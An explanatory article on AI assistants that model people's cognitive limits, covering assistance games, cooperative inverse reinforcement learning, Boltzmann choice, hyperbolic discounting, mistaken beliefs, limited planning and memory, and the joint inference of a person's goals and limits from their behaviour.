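# AI assistants that model people's cognitive limits, and the ethics of influencing what those people believe

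## What an assistant has to know about the person it helps

Assistance for boundedly rational people, a research problem in artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction, concerns AI assistants that take account of people's limited memory, foresight, attention or knowledge when choosing how to help them. The usual approach gives the assistant a user model, a formula for how likely each of the person's possible actions or responses is, given what the person wants and how their thinking is limited. The assistant watches what the person does, works out which wants and limits fit that behaviour, and picks the help that should serve the person best. The field draws on decision theory, reinforcement learning and cognitive science. It also raises ethical questions, since an assistant that can predict how a person thinks may be able to change what that person believes.

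A coding assistant may propose a refactor, which is a rewrite that changes how a program is organised but not what it does. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, observe that a sweeping refactor may improve the code but be too much work to inspect, while a smaller patch does less good but is easier to verify. If the programmer rejects the refactor, the assistant can't tell from the rejection alone whether they dislike the new structure or want it but have no way to check four thousand changed lines before the end of the day. The assistant should drop the idea in the first case and offer the change in smaller pieces in the second.

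A person's actions can mislead an assistant as badly as their refusals can. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) describes a person who prefers vegan food to doughnuts and sets out for a vegan restaurant by a route that passes a doughnut shop. The person expects to resist, but gives in near the shop and regrets it. An assistant that took every action as a sign of preference would conclude that this person likes doughnuts best and steer them towards more doughnuts. To avoid this mistake, the assistant has to estimate two sets of unknown numbers in its user model: goal parameters, which represent what the person wants, and limit parameters, which represent how the person's thinking is limited.

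### Bounded rationality and computational rationality

The idea of building such limits into a theory of choice goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Economic theory in the 1950s assumed an "economic man" who knows the relevant facts, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people perform these calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed treating a person's limited computing capacity as a constraint on the choice, like a maximum running speed. A seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price for a house can take the first offer that reaches it, without comparing all possible future offers. Simon also tried the idea on two chess positions. Eight further moves by each player allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations, but a player who searches only for clearly won positions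 might need to examine fewer than 100. The term "bounded rationality" dates from 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. A boundedly rational person pursues their goals as well as their limited memory, computation, attention or knowledge allows.

Computational rationality is a stricter theory. It holds that seemingly irrational behaviour is optimal given the agent's own limits and model of the world. Simon's seller settles for an acceptable price; a computational rationalist would also ask which minimum price is best for a seller with that much time and information. The theory appeals to designers of assistants because a program can calculate an optimum. Given a person's goals, limits and subjective task model (their own, possibly mistaken, version of the task, including how they value delayed rewards), the program can predict what they will do.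 It can also work backwards from what they did to infer these things about them.

Whatever a person does, somebody can construct a reward function that makes the behaviour optimal, so assuming that people act optimally predicts nothing by itself. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem for models of rational users in general in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*. They point to bounded rationality as the remedy, because it adds constraints that the theorist cannot choose freely. That is true only where evidence other than the behaviour itself, such as a memory experiment, supports the constraints.

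### The vocabulary of decision theory

Most formal work on assistance models a task as a Markov decision process. A state describes everything relevant at one moment, such as the current code and its failing tests. An action is something an agent can do in that state, and it leads to each possible next state with some probability. A reward is a number that measures how good or bad a step's result is. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

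Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The value V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows the policy from state s onward, including for its first action. Under the best policy, V(s) equals the largest Q-value in that state.

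Suppose a quick patch brings a reward of 4 immediately and nothing afterwards, while a refactor brings nothing immediately and 10 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-values are 4 and 9, so V, the value of the best option, is 9, and choosing the patch gives up 5. With a discount factor of 0.3, the refactor is worth only 3, so the patch is the better choice. Two people with identical rewards can therefore make opposite choices, and an assistant that assumes the wrong discount factor will misread what one of them wants. The difference V − Q measures how much worse an action looks to the agent than the agent's best option.

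Often the agent cannot see the whole state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models this by giving the agent only noisy or incomplete observations of the state. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that helps a person cook. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomato). The robot sees which ingredients the person prepares, but the intended dish is the hidden part of the state. The robot's belief state is the probabilities it assigns to the possible states, for instance 0.5 for each dish at the start.

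Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then dividing by the total so that the results add up to one. Suppose the assistant gives probability 0.5 to the hypothesis that the programmer is willing (they want the new structure but cannot check the entire refactor at once) and 0.5 to the hypothesis that they are unwilling. It proposes one small slice of the refactor, which a willing programmer would accept with probability 0.8 and an unwilling one with probability 0.2. The programmer accepts. The products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which total 0.5, so the probability that the programmer is willing rises to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the assistant had instead proposed the entire refactor, and either kind of programmer would have rejected it with probability 0.9, a rejection would have left the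 probability at 0.5.

The person also has a belief state, which may differ from the assistant's. KL divergence measures by how much. For belief states p and q, it is the sum, over all states x, of p(x) × log(p(x)/q(x)). It is zero when the two agree and large when q gives little probability to states that are likely under p. If the assistant gives probability 0.9 to a bug being in the database code and the programmer gives 0.5, the divergence of the assistant's belief from the programmer's is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. Swapping the two beliefs gives about 0.51, so the order matters. Zhu and colleagues use the same quantity to measure the effort a person spends departing from a habitual response.

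### Planning in order to learn

When an assistant chooses an action, it can consider what it will learn from the person's response. Bayes-adaptive planning does this by treating the assistant's belief about the unknown parameters as part of the state, so the planner accounts for each action's effect on both the task and that belief.

Suppose the assistant can make two proposals before the session ends. Any programmer will accept a routine bug fix, which is worth 4.5. A slice of the refactor is worth 10 if a willing programmer accepts it and nothing otherwise, with the same chances of acceptance as before. The slice's expected immediate value is 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4, so an assistant that considers only the next proposal suggests a bug fix, learns nothing, and suggests another, for a total of 9.

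A Bayes-adaptive assistant considers what it would do after each possible response. If the programmer accepts a slice, the assistant's belief that the programmer is willing rises to 0.8, and another slice has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4. If the programmer rejects it, that belief falls to 0.2 and the assistant goes back to the bug fix, worth 4.5. Acceptance and rejection are equally likely at first, so starting with a slice is worth 4 + 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 9.45. This makes the slice the better first proposal, even though it is worth less than the bug fix on its own.

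De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, point out that an assistant learns more from a suggestion when different kinds of people would react to it differently. Planning ahead to take advantage of this requires a lot of computation, because each further step multiplies the number of responses and beliefs to consider. Practical planners therefore sample possible futures, as De Peuter and Kaski's does, or look only a short way ahead, as Zhu and colleagues' does with two steps.

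### Assistance as a formal problem

Gori and colleagues define assistance as behaviour intended to maximise the person's rewards. The best assistant policy has the highest expected total reward for the person, given the person's own policy. The assistant therefore needs a user model, since it cannot calculate that total without some account of how the person will act.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), first outlined in a 2007 conference paper of the same title, is an early formal treatment of the problem in which only the person's goal is unknown. In its hidden-goal Markov decision process, the person first chooses a goal from a finite list, such as dishes to cook or folders to find. The person and the assistant then take turns, though the assistant may pass. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not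 the goal. Because every past action is evidence about the goal, the assistant's choice depends on the entire history. Even when actions have no random effects, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. Fern and colleagues therefore used approximations, which they tested with human subjects in two game-like environments and on the task of finding folders on a desktop computer. The assistant substantially reduced people's effort.

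In this model the person is part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the person as a second player instead. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. In the cooperative version, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines it. The robot does not adopt the human's desires as its own. If it learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning, its goal should be for the owner to have coffee, not to have coffee itself.

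When a person and a robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot what they value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies, where a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. A person with θ = 0.52 slightly prefers paperclips, and would make two of them if working alone, for a reward of 1.04. Suppose the robot began with all values of θ equally likely and assumed the person was maximising the reward from their own two items. It would infer that θ lies between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, a robot that recognises this as a sign of near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own items but receives a larger total reward.

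Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such a game reduces to a POMDP in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. The planner must still choose among rules that assign a human action to every possible θ. With four actions and ten possible values of θ, there are more than a million such rules. Malik and colleagues removed the need to search through them by computing the human's best response directly during planning.

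Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, treat both models as the basis of what researchers now call assistance games, in which one person and one assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. They add that past analyses assumed both players could see the full state of the world. Under that assumption, the assistant cannot know anything about the world that the person doesn't, so the question of what it should let the person see does not come up.

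De Peuter and Kaski object that the early models of Fern and colleagues and of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat everything that determines the person's behaviour, apart from the reward function, as known in advance. Fern and colleagues, however, allow the person's policy to be arbitrarily poor, and when they do not have it they estimate it from observation, starting from the assumption that people are close to rational. But they estimate only how the person acts, not which limits cause those actions. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the solution is optimal only if the person always picks the best action. Malik and colleagues relaxed this requirement, but their planner must still be given the rule by which the person turns Q-values into choices.

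| Model | What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Fern and colleagues | Unknown | Given, or estimated as a policy |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Unknown | Given: optimally |
| Malik and colleagues | Unknown | Given: a fixed rule based on Q-values |
| Çelikok and colleagues | Given | Unknown |
| De Peuter and Kaski | Unknown | Unknown within a given family of models |

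An assistant that assumes it already knows a person's limits can explain a surprising action only by concluding that the person wants something else, so it will attribute the programmer's rejection to taste. The same kind of assumption also appears outside assistance games. In *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) distinguish the true task from each side's model of itself and each side's model of the other. In the work they surveyed on AI systems that update a person's understanding of a task, researchers implicitly assumed that the system's model of the person matched the person's own.

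*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning spares the designer from specifying a reward function but requires a prior over reward functions, meaning the probabilities the assistant starts with. If the assistant also treats the person's cognitive limits as unknown, the prior has to cover those too. Specifying a prior is still less demanding than getting the reward function exactly right, because evidence can correct a poor prior. But evidence can't correct a prior that gives the truth zero probability, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, which leaves zero unchanged.

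### Who takes the decision

The assistant's role determines how it may use its model of the person. It can act in the person's place, act but let the person override it, or advise.

An assistant that acts in the person's place takes control of the task. De Peuter and Kaski include shared autonomy in this category, where the machine infers a goal from the person's commands and decides how to pursue it. Gori and colleagues use the term "modulation" for interfaces in which all of the person's actions reach the task through the assistant, as when software translates hand movements into cursor movements. An assistant that acts in the person's place has to be cautious when it is unsure of the person's goals, because it cannot count on the person to stop a bad decision.

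Under override, the assistant chooses an action and the person either lets it happen or replaces it. Çelikok and colleagues require, as a design principle, that this arrangement never remove any of the person's options, so the person formally stays in control. But replacing an action has an override cost, meaning the effort or inconvenience involved, and this gives the assistant some room to steer. In the restaurant example, a self-driving car can take a detour of two extra steps to avoid the doughnut shop, and the passenger may allow it because avoiding two steps isn't worth the trouble of taking the wheel.

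Advice leaves the person most in control, because nothing happens until they act. De Peuter and Kaski add that considering a suggestion takes little effort and a bad one can be quickly rejected. They regard the power to refuse as a minimum requirement wherever safety is a concern. In their simulations, a hybrid assistant that could also act for itself earned more reward than one that only advised, but it gave up some of the safety guarantees. The coding assistant is an adviser as long as the programmer must approve each change. How much that approval protects the programmer depends on whether they can judge the changes.

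## Ways to describe a limited decision-maker

An assistant can find only the limits that its user model can represent. User models differ mainly in where they place the source of a person's errors, which may be the act of choosing, how the person values delayed rewards, their beliefs about how the world works, their planning or their memory.

### One act, four explanations

The doughnut example comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). In their version, Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café but turns off on the way and eats at a doughnut shop. An identical doughnut shop is closer to where she started, so her walk is inefficient whether she prefers the café or the doughnuts. At least four explanations fit her behaviour, and they lead to different predictions.

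| Explanation | If she makes the trip again | If someone tells her about the nearer shop | If someone offers a route to the café that avoids doughnuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit: she wanted the café but gave in near the doughnuts | She stops for a doughnut again | No change | She accepts and eats at the café |
| Unusual goal: she wanted a long walk and then a doughnut | She does the same | No change | She declines |
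| Random error: she wanted the café and took a wrong turn | She probably reaches the café | No change | It makes little difference |
| Ignorance: she wanted a doughnut and didn't know about the nearer shop | She does the same | She goes to the nearer shop | She declines |

A limit is a lasting feature of how someone thinks that leads them away from what they want, even when they know the relevant facts. A goal, however odd, is something the person still wants after learning the facts and thinking it over. Random error has no consistent direction, and ignorance ends when the person learns the missing fact. These categories can overlap. If someone keeps forgetting where the nearer shop is, they lack a fact because of a limit, and telling them will help only for a while.

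People seem to draw these distinctions readily. Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate explanations for either Alice's walk or a walk that detoured around the doughnuts. Giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, got the highest ratings, ahead of wanting variety or liking long walks. But the rival explanations were made less likely by what the raters already knew. They had seen two earlier trips that suggested the walker preferred the café, and they had been told that the walker was familiar with the area.

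### The Boltzmann choice rule

The simplest user model, the Boltzmann choice rule, treats all errors alike. The probability that a person chooses option a is proportional to exp(kU(a)), where U(a) is the option's utility, meaning its value to the person, and k sets how reliably they choose the better option. In a task with several steps, the Q-value replaces U. In the earlier example, a programmer chooses between a patch worth 4 and a refactor worth 9. With k = 0, they choose each half the time. With k = 0.2, the refactor is exp(0.2 × 5), or 2.7, times as likely as the patch, so they choose it 73% of the time. With k = 1, they choose it more than 99% of the time.

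The exponential form follows from a trade-off between utility and mental effort. The person starts with a default q, which gives the probabilities of their choices if they don't think about the matter. Thinking moves them to new probabilities p, at a cost proportional to the KL divergence of p from q. They therefore maximise

Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/k) KL(p‖q).

To find the best p, let r(a) = q(a)exp(kU(a))/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the expression above gives

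(1/k) log Z − (1/k) KL(p‖r).

The first term does not depend on p, and the KL divergence is lowest when p = r, so the maximum is at p = r. The person therefore does best by choosing each option with probability proportional to q(a)exp(kU(a)). If the default treats all options equally, this is the simple rule above. As k falls towards zero, the person's choices approach the default, and as k grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option.

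The default can strongly affect what someone chooses. If a programmer's default is to choose patches 90% of the time, then with k = 0.2 they choose the refactor only 23% of the time, even though the refactor is worth more than twice as much to them. Zhu and colleagues make the default lean further towards rejection as a proposed change gets larger.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) explains why the cost should take this form. It treats thinking as a search in which the person draws options at random until one is acceptable. The cost should depend only on the chance that a draw succeeds, rise as that chance falls, and add up across the stages of a search. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so the cost is proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws, which gives the KL term.

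The same search also produces the choices. The programmer draws an option from their default and accepts it with probability exp(k[U(a) − U*]), where U* is the utility of the best option. If they don't accept it, they draw again. With k = 0.2, they always accept the refactor when they draw it and accept the patch with probability 0.37. They choose the refactor 23% of the time, which matches the formula, and take an average of 2.3 draws to decide. With k = 1, they choose it 94% of the time but take an average of 9.4 draws.

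It is less clear how well this cost matches real mental effort. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), an early statement of the theory, left the cost's relation to computing time and memory for future work. Ortega and colleagues assume that a single number can capture all the limits on a person's thinking. That number probably varies with the task. De Peuter and Kaski use one value for coming up with an action and another for comparing it with the assistant's suggestion, because the comparison is easier.

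The Boltzmann rule describes mistakes well when they become rarer as they become more serious. But with an even default, it always makes the better option more likely, so it cannot describe someone who usually picks the option that is worse for them. A skewed default can reproduce that behaviour, but then the modeller has written the error into q without explaining it.

### Hyperbolic discounting

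Some errors consistently run in one direction. For example, a person who discounts hyperbolically multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + gt), where g sets how steeply value falls with delay. Suppose g = 1, a doughnut is worth 4, and a café meal is worth 10 but comes three steps later. Six steps before the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 4/7, or 0.57, and the meal 10/10, or 1.0, so the person heads for the café. One step before the shop, both are worth 2. At the shop, the doughnut is worth 4 and the meal 10/4, or 2.5, so the person stops and eats the doughnut.

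With exponential discounting at 0.95 per step, this reversal never happens. From six steps away, the doughnut is worth 2.94 and the meal 6.30. At the shop, they are worth 4 and 8.57. The meal is worth 2.14 times as much in both cases, because each step closer raises both values by the same proportion. A much less patient person, with a discount factor of 0.5, would prefer the doughnut at every distance and would have gone straight to the nearest doughnut shop.

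Çelikok and colleagues use a formula that helps explain the reversal. With g = 1, the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + t) is the average of the exponential curves λᵗ over all discount factors λ between 0 and 1. Low factors, which represent impatience, contribute to the average at short delays but add almost nothing at long ones. The person therefore makes patient plans for the distant future and impatient choices about the next few minutes.

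What a person will do depends on both their discount curve and whether they foresee their own change of mind. Alice is "naive" in the economists' sense because she expects her preferences at the shop to be the same as at the start. Evans and colleagues contrast her with Beth, a "sophisticated" walker with similar preferences who knows she would give in at the shop and so takes a longer route around it. If there were no such route, Beth would go directly to the nearer doughnut shop, unless she valued the café so much that she expected to resist. An assistant can help Alice by suggesting the detour that Beth finds on her own.

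Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, compared discount curves using an experiment that measured how much weight 67 people gave to money at six delays, from three months to four years. A two-parameter hyperbolic curve fitted much better than the exponential. The curve exp(−(at)ᵇ) fitted slightly better still, although it and the hyperbola were nearly indistinguishable on a graph. Standard statistical criteria favoured exp(−(at)ᵇ), but Cueva's criterion, which penalises a model for being able to fit many different patterns of data, favoured the hyperbola.

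The comparison fitted one curve to everybody, so it cannot show that any one person discounts hyperbolically. A group of consistent people who differ in patience could produce the same result, because exponential curves can average out to a hyperbola. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, found a similar ambiguity in experiments on inconsistent choice, where differences between people were enough to explain patterns that an analyst might have attributed to the difficulty of comparing the options.

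### Mistaken beliefs about how the world works

A person can also plan well with a wrong idea of what their actions will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, describe such a person with the Boltzmann rule, in which the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), but they calculate the Q-value from the person's own beliefs:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

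The sum is over possible next states s′, R is the reward, and γ is the discount factor. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability the person assigns to reaching s′, which may differ from the true probability.

Çelikok and colleagues simulate a person who collects food on a grid where every move fails with probability 0.1. The person believes that straight moves fail with probability 0.1 + ε and diagonal moves with probability 0.1 + 2ε. At ε = 0.45, they think a straight move succeeds with probability 0.45 and a diagonal one never does. If one diagonal move or two straight ones would reach the same square, they put the chance of success at 0 for the diagonal move and 0.45², or about 0.20, for the straight ones, so the two straight moves are the right decision given their beliefs. The true probabilities are 0.9 for the diagonal move and 0.81 for the straight ones.

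Real people have mistaken beliefs of this kind. Reddy and colleagues cite a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. In their own study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The researchers' estimates of the players' beliefs explained their actions better than the game's true physics did. These estimates also let a program help players by working out where a player expected a command to take the craft, then choosing the command that would actually take it there.

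This kind of model can explain too much. If a person is pursuing a single target, an observer can account for anything they do by supposing they believe every action leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore estimated beliefs from several tasks whose goals were already known. They also tried assuming that the person expects only outcomes that some real action could produce. A person can be wrong about how things are related as well as about numbers. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) gives the example of an agent with a superstition that independent sources of reward rise and fall together.

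People may also misuse probabilities that they know. The economist Drazen Prelec proposed that a person treats a probability p as if it were w(p) = exp(−d(−ln p)ᶜ), where c and d are numbers that vary between people. With d = 1 and c = 0.5, a 1% chance counts as 12% and a 99% chance as 90%. A programmer with these values would worry too much about a change that has a 1% chance of breaking the software, even after reading the correct figure, because learning the odds would correct a false belief but not change how they weight those odds.

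Cueva also reanalysed the choices of 179 people who had each put a price on 50 lotteries, this time fitting each person separately, unlike in the discounting analysis. By Cueva's criterion, the best model for 158 of these people included probability weighting, and for 86 of the 158 a single weighting parameter was enough.

### Limited planning and search

People often cannot think far enough ahead to discover what their best option is. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, represent this with an inference budget n, the amount of computation a person does before acting. In their maze model, the person rates each action by the best position they could reach in n steps if they started with it:

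Qₙ(s, a) = the highest estimated value V among those positions.

They then choose an action with probability proportional to exp(Qₙ(s, a)). The budget can vary from one decision to the next, so the full prediction averages over the budgets a person is likely to use.

A programmer might have to choose between a quick fix that leads to a result worth 4 in two steps and a redesign that leads to one worth 10 in five steps but shows no sign of its value until then. A programmer who looks three steps ahead sees only the 4 and favours the fix, while one who looks five steps ahead favours the redesign. An impatient programmer might also choose the fix, because they know about the 10 but give it little weight. Pointing out the later benefit would change the short-sighted programmer's mind but not the impatient one's. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*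 (2026), which studies AI models rather than people, distinguishes short-sightedness from impatience by estimating both a probability of planning only one step ahead and a discount.

The Boltzmann rule depends only on the true value of each option, so it does not account for how hard an option is to find. Jacob and colleagues illustrate this with two mazes and an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The best route to the orange star is equally short in both mazes, but in one it is harder to find, and there the agent settles for the blue star. The Boltzmann rule predicts the same choice in both. An assistant that recognised the search problem could solve it by hinting which way to go first.

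*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to plans that fail. Its simulated planner draws a random search budget, explores that many states, follows a partial plan to the most promising one, then plans again. In one maze, each key opens only one door. The planner uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to a blue gem, and so fails to collect the two other keys it needed. It can no longer reach the gem, even though the gem was its goal throughout.

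An observer who assumes random errors tends to misread such episodes. In another maze, the planner turned back to fetch a second key, which suggested that it wanted the blue gem. An observer using the Boltzmann rule still favoured the yellow one, because under that rule a person may easily undo what they have just done. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to guess the goal in ten episodes, six of which showed inefficient or failed plans. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with those of the limited-planning model and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann model. This small pilot tested how people interpret someone else's actions, not how they plan their own.

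Jacob and colleagues' budget model predicted 44% of moves in simulated mazes, against 20% for a Boltzmann model, but the simulated agents had been built to follow the budget model. The evidence from people's decisions is more modest. In a game where one person describes a colour and another has to pick it out, the budget model scored 84.0% and the Boltzmann model 83.9% when the researchers grouped players by skill. When they grouped games by difficulty, the Boltzmann model led by 83.5% to 82.7%. In human chess, the budget model predicted 44.17% of moves, against 43.77% for a search model that varied how far players relied on habitual moves. The estimated budgets also rose with a player's rating, the strength of the opponent and the time allowed for each move, which is more telling than these small margins.

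Search models also depend on a guess about how the person judges unfinished plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested theirs on simulated people stacking blocks to spell words. Three-quarters of the way through, the model identified the right word 87% of the time if the simulated person estimated the remaining work the way it assumed, and 43% if they used a cruder estimate. With five real people, the figure was 73%.

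### Imperfect memory

People can hold wrong beliefs because they have forgotten or misremembered what they saw. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model this in two stages. First, a memory process with a limit parameter θ corrupts the record of past observations and actions. The person then applies Bayes' rule to the corrupted record as if it were accurate, which gives a belief state b̃. They choose each action a with probability proportional to exp(τQ(b̃, a)), where τ plays the same role as k.

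Someone who left their phone in the kitchen might give the kitchen a probability of 0.9 while they remember leaving it there. If the memory fades, they fall back on where the phone usually is, perhaps 0.5 for their bag, 0.3 for the desk and 0.2 for the kitchen, and search the bag first. Their belief has changed although they have learned nothing new, which could not happen to someone with a perfect memory if the world stayed the same. An observer who assumed a perfect memory might conclude that they wanted something else from the bag. This model of forgetting is less accurate for people who know that their memory is poor, since they would trust a vague recollection less than a vivid one.

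### Structured models and added noise

These models can be combined. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) pairs a limited search with a Boltzmann choice among the resulting actions, and most of the models above use the Boltzmann rule to account for any remaining error. The main distinction between user models is whether they include any cause of mistakes besides noise.

Evans and colleagues show the difference with three trips by one person, who ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once. Under the Boltzmann rule with an even default, an option chosen twice as often as another has a utility higher by (ln 2)/k. Whatever the value of k, the rule therefore implies that this person prefers doughnuts and that the café was a slip. The model with hyperbolic discounting gave a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café. More trips past the doughnut shop would only strengthen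 the noise-based conclusion, because a consistent bias doesn't average out as random errors do.

The two models also make different predictions for other routes. The noise-based model predicts mostly doughnuts wherever the person walks, while the structured one predicts the café whenever the path stays clear of the shops. An assistant's help usually changes the person's situation, so two user models can fit past behaviour about equally well and still predict different effects from that help. Evans and colleagues make a related point about a smoker who wants to quit. A model might predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

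Adding structure to a model can make it harder to identify the process behind the data, because a more flexible model can fit data that a simpler process produced. Cueva simulated choices from a standard model of risk and compared it with a rival that used probability weighting. Both had two adjustable numbers, but the rival could fit a wider range of patterns. Two common statistical criteria identified the true model in only 48% of the simulations, about the same rate as random guessing.

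Recent work on human choices shows the same tension. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) examines two families of models. In "shortlisting" models, a person rules out some options and then chooses among the rest. In "limited-attention" models, a person chooses the best option they notice. Together, the two families accounted for nearly all the behaviour in the data. The limited-attention models explained more of it, but they allow more patterns of choice. They also make preferences harder to infer, because a person who passes over an option may never have noticed it.

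Richer models don't always come closer to human behaviour. *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* (2025) compared several models of how people learn to plan better. In simulations, no version with extra mechanisms reproduced people's rate of finding the good strategy significantly better than the plain version did. The version that best explained the data also varied between participants, so an assistant may have to work out which kind of model suits a person before it can estimate its parameters.

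## Working out a person's limits and goals from what they do

An assistant has to estimate a person's goals and limits together, because what an action reveals about someone's goal depends on how that person thinks.

### The joint posterior

Let G stand for the goal parameters and L for the limit parameters. The assistant starts with a prior probability P(G, L) for each combination. After it has watched actions a₁ to aₜ in states s₁ to sₜ, Bayes' rule gives

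P(G, L | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(G, L) × P(a₁ | s₁, G, L) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, G, L),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is the joint posterior. The user model supplies every factor after the prior.

Suppose someone usually keeps their phone in their bag and their keys in the kitchen. This morning they left the phone in the kitchen and the keys in the bag, and the assistant saw both. Now they are looking for one of the two. They would look where they left it if their memory is good, and in its usual place if their memory is poor, each with probability 0.9. They open the bag, see the keys, leave them and keep looking. Someone who wanted the phone would leave the keys with probability 0.9, compared with 0.1 for someone who wanted the keys.

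| Explanation | Prior | Chance of opening the bag | Posterior | Chance of leaving the keys | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the phone, good memory | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Wants the phone, poor memory | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Wants the keys, good memory | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Wants the keys, poor memory | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

After the person opens the bag, two explanations remain. Either they want the phone and have forgotten where it is, or they want the keys and remember where they are. The probability that they want the phone is still 0.5, and so is the probability that their memory is poor. An assistant that stored only these two probabilities would lose the information that the person's memory is poor if they want the phone and good if they want the keys.

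When the person then leaves the keys, the probability that they want the phone rises to 0.90, and the probability that they have a poor memory rises to 0.82. In this example, whether they leave the keys depends only on their goal, but it still changes the estimate of their memory, because a person who wants the phone and opens the bag has probably forgotten where the phone is.

An assistant that assumed the person had a good memory would do worse. After the person opened the bag, it would give the keys a probability of 0.9 and might offer to fetch them. After the person left the keys, it would lower that probability back to 0.5.

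### Why behaviour alone is not enough

The assistant in this example considered only four explanations, and in all of them the person is trying to get what they want. Nothing in the person's behaviour justifies ruling out other explanations.

Part of the problem arises even with perfectly rational people, because several reward functions can account for the same choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a challenge that econometrics shares with machine learning. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged. If the observer knows that the person acts optimally, watching them in enough different environments can remove much of the rest.

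Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching a person for longer is not enough to work out what they want if the observer doesn't know how rational they are. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, so the person's policy π is p(R). Even an observer who knows π completely can't determine R, because every possible reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

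The person looking for the phone could therefore be any of these:

- someone who wants the phone and looks for it with a poor memory (p, R);
- someone who wants to avoid the phone and is consistently bad at avoiding it (−p, −R), where the planner −p treats every reward as its negative, so that the two minus signs cancel;
- someone who wants nothing and behaves this way anyway;
- someone who wants to perform exactly these actions, each for its own sake, and does so perfectly.

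A scientist with several theories that fit the data would usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and showed that choosing the simplest doesn't help here. A short extra program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But the explanation that the person wants nothing, and the explanation that they want exactly these actions, each add only a few lines to the policy, so both are about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation that the person wants to avoid the phone is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one.

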